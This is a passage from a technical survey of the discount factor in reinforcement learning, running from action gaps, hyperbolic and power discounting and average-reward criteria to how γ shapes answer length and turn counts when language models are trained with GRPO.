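They concluded that the problem is how much the gaps differ between states. A simplified row of states might have a reward of 1 at the left end, with no penalty and no randomness. In a state n moves from the reward, moving left is worth γⁿ⁻¹. Moving right adds two steps, so it is worth γⁿ⁺¹. The gap between the two values is γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ²), which shrinks with distance. Forty steps further from the reward, the gap is a third smaller at γ = 0.99, 68 times smaller at γ = 0.9, and about a trillion times smaller at γ =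 0.5.

To choose correctly in every state, a network that shares parameters has to keep its error below the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Standard training reduces the average squared error, which may leave errors of similar size across states. Errors too small to change the choice of action near the reward would then exceed the gaps further away. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and say it needs more experiments.

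It may also explain why a low γ worked in Tetris. A Tetris player clears a line every few pieces, so the next reward is usually close. In the row of 50 states, the reward can be dozens of steps away, and at that distance the gap is almost zero.

Their remedy is to store the logarithm of each value. In the simplified row, the gap between the logarithms for moving left and right is 2 ln(1/γ), however far away the reward is. In practice, they add a small constant, γᵏ, before taking the logarithm. This avoids the logarithm of zero and sets the smallest value the agent can represent well, roughly that of a reward of 1 k steps away.

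Storing values as logarithms doesn't change the agent's objective. For each update, the agent converts the stored logarithm back to an ordinary value, discounts it, adds the reward, and takes the logarithm of the result. A larger value always has a larger logarithm, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Taking the logarithm of the rewards themselves, however, would change how the agent ranks outcomes.

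The method is harder to get right when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a value of 1 or 0.01 with equal probability, its average value is 0.505. Averaging the logarithms of the two values and converting back gives 0.1, so the agent would undervalue risky actions. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore do part of the averaging on ordinary values. They also estimate gains and losses separately, because a negative number has no logarithm. They prove that the method converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning, provided the step sizes shrink suitably.

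With this change, their agent solved the row of 50 states at every γ they tested. They also added it to a deep Q-network and compared the two versions on 55 Atari games. When they tuned γ on six of the games, the standard network did best at 0.99 and the logarithmic one at 0.96, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 25. The logarithmic network performed strongly at that setting, but van Seijen and colleagues doubt that the shorter horizon alone explains it. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not improve performance further.

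Van Seijen and colleagues also give a reason for a low γ that does not involve errors. In one of their tasks, the agent has 12 steps to collect several objects. With a high γ, the optimal policy goes for the large object first and runs out of time, while with a low γ it takes a nearer, smaller object first and collects everything. The learning algorithm maximises an endless discounted sum that does not account for the deadline, so a lower γ happens to fit the real score better in this task.

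### Limits on planning depth

An agent that plans by simulating the future can also look too far ahead. Jiang and colleagues tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search on a task whose episodes last hundreds of steps, using a correct simulator. The best planning depth was intermediate, below the maximum of 20 they tried. It increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. With few simulations, the search samples too little of the distant future to estimate its value well.

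Learned models of the environment add errors of their own. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that plans with such a model, carries out one action, and then plans again from what it observes. Across four control tasks, the best planning horizon ranged from 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took more than three times as long.

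The right planning depth can also vary within one task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. The method learned more efficiently than those it was compared with.

### Fewer updates instead of a lower γ

High discount factors still cause problems in recent systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) covers agents that adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. The best γ depended on how the designers had written the reward. A higher γ improved results with two of the reward functions, especially on larger problems. With a third, which shifted the rewards, a higher γ tended to make results worse, and the agent learned best at the default of 0.99.

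More data and larger networks did not remove the difficulty of training with a long horizon in tests by Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), reported in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. The four simulated robot tasks included rearranging cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from fixed data sets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. Enlarging the networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but not to the point of mastery.

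Park and colleagues blame the long chain of estimates, in which each update relies on a later estimate that may be wrong. They isolated the effect in a task where the agent must enter a long combination and one wrong action sends it back to the start. Versions of the task had between 256 and 4,096 states, and γ was 1. An agent whose updates spanned one step learned much less accurate values than one whose updates spanned 64 steps, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

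The 64-step agent adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. For a combination of 4,096 states, this cuts the chain from about 4,096 updates to 64. γ stays the same, so the agent gives distant rewards as much weight as before.

Multi-step updates also improved results on many of the robot tasks. Splitting the policy in two brought other gains, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. The tasks were idealised simulations, and multi-step updates assume that the recorded behaviour was close to optimal over short stretches.

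At the extreme, an agent can wait until an episode ends and learn from the whole return, without relying on any estimate of later values. Errors then no longer accumulate from one estimate to the next, but the return varies more because it depends on every chance event in the episode. Most language-model training works this way, and developers commonly set γ to 1 because every response has a finite length, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

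## What changes if the future is not discounted at one constant rate?

With a constant γ, every extra step of delay cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion. But the weight could also fall quickly at first and slowly later, or depend on the agent's age or situation. A designer can also drop discounting and judge an agent by its average reward. Some of these rules change how far ahead an agent looks and can also make it abandon its own plans.

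### Time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define a plan as a choice of action for every situation the agent might reach. So an agent can react to news and still be time-consistent, as long as it reacts the way it would have chosen in advance.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 after d steps or a reward of 15 two steps after that. With a constant γ, the two are worth 10γᵈ and 15γᵈ⁺². Dividing both by γᵈ leaves 10 and 15γ², so the choice doesn't depend on d. The agent prefers the 15 if γ is above 0.816 and the 10 if γ is lower.

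Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1+κd), where a larger κ (kappa) means steeper discounting. With κ = 1, a reward of 10 five steps away is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and a reward of 15 seven steps away is worth 15/8 = 1.88, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the 10 is three steps away, both are worth 2.5. When the 10 is available immediately, it is worth 10 and the 15 is worth only 5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 10.

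People also reverse their preferences as rewards get closer. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 study of such reversals and note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

The reversal can leave the agent worse off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). With κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home without using the membership.

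An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its later selves as other players in a game and work backwards from what they will do. In the gym example, it would foresee going home, so it would not buy the membership. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has a solution under fairly general conditions, but it may have several, with different rewards. They see this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

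Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent can be inconsistent even if it gives full weight to every reward it considers. Their example agent considers only the current step and the next. It can stop at any time for a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Stopping one step later always gives a slightly larger reward, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon, though Lattimore and Hutter say serious failures seem rare, presumably because most games don't have rewards like these.

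Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that a constant rate is the only consistent rule if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter extended this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as it gets older. For example, an agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 and none afterwards is consistent, because its cut-off doesn't move.

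Lamont and colleagues also observed procrastination in their environment with rewards of 4 and 1,000. At κ = 1.8, a hyperbolic agent planned at every step to collect one more reward of 4 and then set off for the 1,000, but it never set off in 200 steps. This value of κ is puzzling because they report short-sighted behaviour below 1.8 and far-sighted behaviour above it, the reverse of what the formula implies. The formula also implies that an agent would start to procrastinate in this way only at a κ of about 6 to 8.

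### Hyperbolic discounting from uncertain risk

Hyperbolic discounting can also be a reasonable response to danger when an agent doesn't know how large the risk is, as the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed in 1998. If the agent knows its chance of being stopped at each step, that risk justifies a constant γ instead.

Suppose an agent survives each step with probability 0.5 in half of all environments and 0.99 in the other half. An agent that can't tell which kind it is in has a 74.5 per cent chance of surviving the first step. If it survives ten steps, it is almost certainly in the safer kind, and its chance of surviving the next is about 98.9 per cent. Averaged over both kinds, the probability of still being alive falls steeply at first and then slowly.

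Sozou's result uses a continuous range of risks. If the risk per unit of time is λ, the agent survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ for γ = e^(−λ). If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, its overall chance of survival is

∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+κt)

This is the hyperbolic weight. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account leaves out any dislike of waiting. In that account, a high κ means the agent thinks the risk is large.

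Uncertainty about risk does not by itself cause reversals, because an agent can learn from its own survival. After T steps, the average risk it expects should fall from κ to κ/(1+κT). In the choice between 10 and 15, an agent that starts with κ = 1 and survives five steps should then use κ = 1/6. The 15 is now worth 15/(1 + 2/6) = 11.25, so the agent waits as planned. It switches to the 10 only if it keeps using κ = 1.

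### Learning many horizons at once

The Bellman equation is a poor fit for hyperbolic discounting because it multiplies the next state's value by a single γ. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* works around this by using the fact that the average of γ^(κt) over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+κt). A hyperbolic value is therefore an average of ordinary values, each with its own constant discount factor. The agent learns a limited number of these values in one neural network and combines them.

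William Fedus and colleagues, who designed the method, first tested it on a single choice between paths. Path i was i² steps long and ended in a reward of i, so longer paths gave larger rewards but exposed the agent to more danger. Each episode had a hidden risk, drawn from Sozou's distribution with κ = 0.05. When the agent assumed the correct κ, the mean squared error of its path values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ.

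An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the right path but misjudged the value of others. It would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, although the average value under these risks is 1.67. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on assuming the right distribution of risks. Its error was 0.493 when it assumed twice the true κ and 0.814 when it assumed half. When the risks came from a uniform distribution, its error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

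The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong version of the deep Q-network, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained an agent that learned the same range of horizons but chose its actions using one fixed γ. It did nearly as well, so the gain seems to come from learning many horizons rather than from acting hyperbolically. Predicting returns over several horizons gives the shared network extra training, even if the agent acts on only one of them. However, the method worked poorly with Rainbow's way of choosing which past experiences to replay.

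### Power discounting

Under power discounting, a reward that arrives at step t of the agent's life has the weight t^(−β), where β is a number above 1. The weights are tied to fixed dates, so the agent is time-consistent, and it also becomes more far-sighted with age. If β is close to 1, a delay roughly equal to the agent's age halves a reward's weight, which is about 10 steps at age 10 and 1,000 at age 1,000. The agent that learns from its own survival behaves similarly, because the risk it expects falls as it ages.

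The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed horizon, but the agent may miss distant rewards early on. Lamont and colleagues tested β = 1.01 in the same environment. For about 100 steps, the agent took only the rewards of 4. It then sometimes collected the reward of 1,000, and finally followed the path to it without a break. It never departed from its plans and finished with a total of 15,412, compared with 33,000 for an agent that is far-sighted throughout.

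Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing horizon, but the weights alone don't explain why the change took so long. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 six steps ahead is worth about 140, while the rewards of 4 available up to then are worth about 10 in total. An agent that computed these values exactly would have followed the path from the start, so the inexact search probably caused much of the delay.

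### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Pitis argues that rational preferences can require a discount that depends on the situation. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer rates staying on the high path at 50, the middle at 0 and the low at 100, and also rates four plans that include jumps.

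In a model with three states and γ = 0.9, the ratings for the low path and the four plans determine the reward for every move. Those rewards imply a value of −30 for staying high and −20 for staying in the middle. Both values are wrong, and their order is reversed. Pitis shows that the same reversal happens at every constant γ below 1.

The designer's ratings nevertheless satisfy all seven of Pitis's conditions for rational preferences. Four are standard conditions from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Another is a form of time consistency, which requires the agent to rank future plans the same way just before and just after an action. Two utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so

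utility before the action = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility after it

The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. The argument allows Γ to vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. This is consistent with Strotz's result, which covers only discounts that depend on delay alone.

A constant γ can still produce the right behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that gives the correct best policy and the correct values for that policy. But the constant-γ model may rank worse policies in the wrong order, which matters because an agent in a complex environment may never find the best policy.

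Later work examined when rewards can express a goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions). They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

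This extra condition requires that when the same event comes before two different futures, it scales the difference in their values by a factor, γ, that is the same for any two futures. γ can vary between events but must lie between 0 and 1. If γ is always 1, an agent facing two equally likely futures doesn't care which of them the event delays. In this framework, the agent's preferences determine γ, and with it whether the objective is discounted, episodic or average reward.

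Pitis allows a discount factor above 1, but Bowling and colleagues don't. Earlier authors had argued for a limit of 1 because values would grow without bound if an event with a higher factor kept repeating. Pitis replies that an agent needn't value impossible sequences, such as a chess game with the same pawn move made again and again.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions also exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out goals that are incomparable or can't be traded off against each other. Some philosophers think justice and mercy are incomparable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that the theorem also depends on how Bowling and colleagues define preferences over policies, and calls for more work on alternatives.

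### Average reward

A designer can avoid discounting by judging an agent on its average reward per step over an endless run. The bus engine agent that replaces every worn engine spends two thirds of its time at low mileage, so it averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that never replaces the engine averages 0.2.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) recommends this criterion for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as cooling a data centre. The usual definition of an optimal discounted policy requires it to be at least as good as every other policy in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. But a neural network or other function approximator can represent only some policies, and the optimal one may not be among them.

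Suppose a cooling system can represent only two policies. One is worth 10 from a hot start and 4 from a cold start, and the other is worth 6 and 8. Neither is better in both states, so the usual definition of an optimal policy can't be used to choose between them. Naik and colleagues conclude that discounting with function approximation isn't an optimisation problem, because there is no single quantity to maximise.

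We could score each policy with a single number by taking a weighted average of its discounted state values. If we weight each state by how often the policy visits it, this number is the policy's average reward divided by 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. The policies then rank in the same order for every γ, so discounting doesn't affect which one is best.

The discount factor γ can still affect the agent's behaviour, because common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising average reward. A low γ therefore makes the agent short-sighted. Naik and colleagues argue that raising γ is not a practical fix, since designers rarely know the threshold above which the best policy stops changing, and learning becomes less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) says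 raising γ works best when the action gaps are large.

The main reply to Naik and colleagues is to weight states by where the agent starts, which gives every policy a single discounted score, even with function approximation. They reject this weighting because it gives too much importance to the start of a task that never ends, when the agent may be in states it will never revisit. But a designer who will deploy a robot once, from a known position, may have good reason to care most about its early years. Discounting can therefore define an optimisation problem, and the disagreement is about whether that is the right problem to solve.

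Optimizing average reward doesn't remove the difficulties of function approximation either. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) explains that changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so guarantees that hold when each state has its own table entry may fail. It describes designing deep learning methods for average reward as an open problem.

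A finite stretch of rewards does not affect the long-run average, so a policy that loses 1 at every step for a million steps and then earns 1 forever scores the same as one that earns 1 from the start. Bowling and colleagues compare running totals instead, and prefer the policy whose total is eventually higher and stays higher. This breaks the tie, because the first policy stays 2 million behind after the first million steps.

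However, comparing running totals still justifies enormous sacrifices for tiny permanent gains. If the first policy earned 1.001 per step after its million losses, its total would catch up after another 2 billion steps, and both criteria would rank it higher. An agent with γ = 0.999 would reject that policy because it gives almost no weight to rewards a million steps away.

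## What does the discount factor do when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe this in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. The only randomness is in how the model picks its tokens. An episode ends when the model marks its answer as finished or reaches a length limit. The reward usually comes only then, for example 1 if the answer passes a program's check and 0 if it doesn't.

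Most of the usual reasons for discounting don't apply here, because every answer ends and the model usually learns from the complete return. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. The remaining reason to discount is to favor earlier rewards, which here means favoring shorter answers.

### A price on length

If an answer of T tokens earns a reward R at the end, its return from the first token is γᵀ⁻¹R. With γ = 1, the return is R regardless of length. With γ = 0.999, the return is about 37 per cent of R for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and 14 per cent for one of 2,000. When a model works with tools, designers often count each turn (one message or tool call) as one step. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the return for a success after 20 turns is about 38 per cent of R.

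Discounting therefore reduces the reward for a correct answer the longer the model takes to give it. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right and could write 100 more tokens to check its work. At γ = 0.999, the extra tokens reduce the reward by nearly 10 per cent, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance above 66 per cent. At γ = 0.9999, anything above 60.6 per cent is enough. Strong discounting can even favour guessing over solving the problem. At γ = 0.999, a guess after 200 tokens with a one in six chance of being right has a slightly higher expected reward than an answer after 2,000 tokens that is certain to be right.

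The model can only trade its chance of success against the length of its answer. There is no smaller reward to take along the way, so this isn't quite the choice between a reward of 1 now and 10 later. Whether such training also limits what the model aims for is a separate question.

Developers usually control answer length by changing the reward instead. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers over a length limit and lowers the limit during training, and DAPO, which applies a penalty that grows once an answer passes a threshold. Another method, LCPO, puts a token budget in the prompt and trains the model to keep to it. Discounting needs no target length, and its penalty applies from the first token. Yang and colleagues call its use for length control largely unexplored and suggest testing it in combination with these methods.

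Discounting also differs from a fixed penalty per token in how it treats wrong answers. With discounting, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. A fixed penalty lowers the reward with every token, so a model facing a problem it has no chance of solving does best to stop at once.

### Accuracy first, brevity second

Ayoub and colleagues worked out what a model should do when this price is very small. Let p be the probability that a policy produces a correct answer, and L the average length of its correct answers. When γ is close to 1, the expected return is approximately

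p − (1−γ) p (L − 1)

The first term is accuracy and the second is the penalty for length. As γ approaches 1, the second term shrinks towards zero, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal at every γ close enough to 1, is therefore as accurate as possible, and its responses are no longer than that accuracy requires.

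Their example of a quick, risky route and a slower, sure one shows what goes wrong when γ is not close enough to 1. It compares three policies. The quick policy finishes at step 2 and succeeds with probability p, so it is worth pγ. The other two always succeed, finishing at step 4 with probability q and at step 3 otherwise, so each is worth (1−q)γ² + qγ³. The table uses p = 0.9, with q = 0.1 for one of the sure policies and q = 0.5 for the other.

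| γ | Quick, succeeds 90% of the time | Sure, extra step 10% of the time | Sure, extra step 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.770 |

At γ = 1, the two sure policies tie, so training does not discourage the extra step. At γ = 0.95, the faster sure policy is best. When γ is below about 0.91, the quick policy is better than the faster sure policy.

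How close γ must be to 1 for the approximation to work depends on the length of the answers. In this example they take two to four steps, and 0.95 is close enough. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, even 0.999 is too low. When success is certain, the formula gives a value of almost 0, but the true value is 0.37. At γ = 0.99999, discounting reduces the reward for the same answer by only 1 per cent.

The threshold also differs from one problem to the next. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of problems, some γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. But this γ must exceed the highest threshold in the set, so one problem that needs a long answer can raise the γ required for all the others. They also derive a general bound on the threshold, but it depends on the number of texts the model could write and is far too close to 1 to use. In practice, they lower γ until training accuracy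 starts to fall.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning, which the model must enclose in tags. They don't count tokens in the final answer, and they don't discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out the tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

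Ayoub and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model trained with discounting can otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

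A discounted model writes shorter answers, so it learns from less text per question. Wherever this difference mattered, the discounted model was given more attempts at each question, or the undiscounted model was given fewer, to make the comparison fair.

The experiments tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to competition questions (such as AIME).

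| Model | Test | Accuracy (%), γ = 1 → γ below 1 | Average tokens, γ = 1 → γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
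| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The accuracy gains on the competition tests are less reliable than they look. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's rise of 5.3 points is fewer than two extra problems per run.

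Ayoub and colleagues also chose γ in a way that favours finding no loss of accuracy. They tried several values, kept those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The results therefore show that a search can find a discount that doesn't reduce accuracy for these models and problems, but a discount picked without a search may well reduce it. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make it less accurate.

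GRPO may partly explain why accuracy held up. In its standard form, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes two correct answers, one with 200 tokens of reasoning and one with 300. Their rewards are 0.980 and 0.970 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.82 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999. In both cases, the resulting scores are +1 and −1. On questions that the model always gets right, the pressure to be brief is therefore strong even when γ is very close to 1.

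If every answer in a group is wrong, all the correctness rewards are 0, so discounting does not favor shorter answers. If some are right and some wrong, correctness affects the rewards more than length does, provided γ is close enough to 1. Discounting therefore favors short answers most strongly on questions the model already answers reliably.

### Losses on longer tasks

Discounting did much more harm in the tests reported in *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). These tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent carries out requests over as many as 50 turns. One request might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. Automatic checks on the final state of the apps determine whether the agent succeeded.

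Their training method runs the same checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. The credit for a turn has two parts. One is an undiscounted score for the whole attempt, compared with other attempts at the same task. The other is the return from that turn onwards, discounted by γ per turn.

Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed from 68.5 to 71.5 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2 to 78.2 per cent for one with 9 billion, and from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent for one with 35 billion. With γ at 0.95, the larger models did no better than the smallest. The same change improved an earlier method, GiGPO, by 5.5 points for the 9-billion model and 17.4 points for the 35-billion model, but made almost no difference for the 4-billion model.

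Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. At γ = 0.95, adding a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5 per cent of the discounted rewards still to come. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn is wasted or fetches information that the agent needs. When all attempts in a group succeed at a task, their whole-attempt scores are equal, so they differ only in the discounted part of their credit. The shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92 to 94 per cent of such groups, but in only 5 to 16 per cent when Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1.

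The discounted agents duly took fewer turns, and their success rates fell most on tasks that were not easy.

| Model and task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 → γ = 0.95 | Success (%), γ = 1 → γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3 → 92.6 |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8 → 69.0 |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2 → 17.9 |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2 → 88.6 |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7 → 64.8 |
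| 9B, hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4 → 9.8 |

The 9B model lost 6.6 points on easy tasks and half of its successes on hard ones. Ma and colleagues write that success on easy tasks barely changed, which is true of the 4B model but not the 9B.

We can use γ = 0.95 to check roughly whether the turns saved made up for these losses. On medium tasks, the 9B model saved 3.5 turns, which makes each success worth about 20 per cent more. It would break even if its success rate fell from 78.7 to 66 per cent, and the actual figure was 64.8. On hard tasks, it saved about seven turns and would break even at 13.5 per cent, but it reached only 9.8, so it gave up more accuracy than its own discount factor would justify. The calculation is rough because the turn counts are averages that include failed attempts.

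One likely reason is that a single model handles every task, so a habit of finishing early can spread from easy tasks to hard ones. Ma and colleagues tested a version that discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The agent already completed these tasks reliably, but overall completion still fell by 4.5 points for the 9B model and 4.3 for the 35B model. On hard tasks, the 9B model's success rate fell from 19.4 to 15.4 per cent. The 4B model was unaffected.

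The experiment isn't a clean test of a discounted objective, because when γ is below 1, one part of the credit rewards success at any length while the other favours speed. Discounting also made training less stable. Across three runs, the completion rate of the 35B model had a standard deviation of 7.4 points with the discount and 0.9 without it.

### Fewer turns in a guessing game

In some tasks, the shortest solution is also the most skilful. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language models, describes a game in which the agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time, which never takes more than six guesses.

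Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on this game with different values of γ per turn. With lower values, the agent made fewer guesses and came closer to binary search. In a sample game, the agent with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly concluded that the number was 22. The agent with γ = 0.999 used up ten guesses, including one repeat, without finding its number.

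They attribute the failure at 0.999 to a lack of incentive to finish early. But any γ between 0 and 1 favours the earliest success, so binary search is the best strategy at 0.999 too. The incentive is only smaller than at 0.9. At γ = 0.9, finding the number on the fifth guess is worth 0.66 and finding it on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the two are worth 0.996 and 0.991. With γ this close to 1, the difference can easily disappear in the random variation between games, so the agent may never learn to finish early.

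### Discounting in group-based training

Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO cannot provide this incentive in tasks with many turns. An episode can last thousands of steps if each token counts as an action, but a game has only as many steps as turns if each response does. To use GRPO over several turns, developers usually treat the whole interaction as a single action with a single reward. With only one step, a per-step discount has no effect, so γ is effectively fixed at 1. Developers who want a fast agent have to limit the number of turns instead.

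Ayoub and colleagues show in their experiments that this claim is too strong. They use GRPO and treat each response as a single sequence with one reward, but they multiply that reward by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, before comparing it with the others in the group. A developer could do the same with turns. Shorter successes would then score higher, which is the incentive that Liu and colleagues say is missing. Ma and colleagues also use a discount factor, γ = 0.95, in a group-based method, although they got better results without it.

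Standard GRPO can't give different turns different credit. If a model succeeds after 20 turns and γ = 0.95, discounting the final reward turn by turn gives the first turn a return of 0.38 and the last turn a return of 1, while discounting the reward for the whole sequence gives every turn 0.38. Both methods favour a shorter success over a longer one, but only the turn-by-turn method gives more credit to the turns closest to the reward.

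### Why the results differ

How much a given γ shrinks the final reward depends on the number of steps. In the guessing game, where γ was 0.9, a game of six guesses keeps 59 per cent of its final reward. A hard AppWorld task of 31 turns keeps only about 21 per cent, even though γ was higher, at 0.95.

Steps also differ in size. If a turn contains 500 tokens, 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token, which discounts the same amount of text much less than 0.999 per token would. The AppWorld discount was harsh because it applied over many turns, and because skipping a turn often meant one less chance to look something up or make a change.

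The choice of step also determines whether discounting encourages the agent to use fewer tokens or fewer turns. With a discount per turn, the length of the text within a turn does not affect the discounting, so an agent in the guessing game can reason for as long as it likes before each guess, up to the length limit, without reducing its reward.

The maths models could use fewer tokens without losing accuracy, so some of their reasoning was evidently unnecessary. In the guessing game, a good player needs fewer turns because it uses each hint better. On AppWorld, the harder tasks seem to need most of their turns. Ayoub and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so their results don't cover problems that need far longer reasoning.

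Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value of γ that preserved accuracy, while Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1. That comparison shows that 0.95 is too low for the larger models on AppWorld, but not that every discount is harmful. A 31-turn success would keep 74 per cent of its final reward at γ = 0.99 and 86 per cent at 0.995. One of these values might shorten the agent's work on AppWorld without much loss.

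### Paying for information

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may need to use early steps to explore so that it can make better choices later. A low γ discourages exploration because it reduces the value of later rewards.

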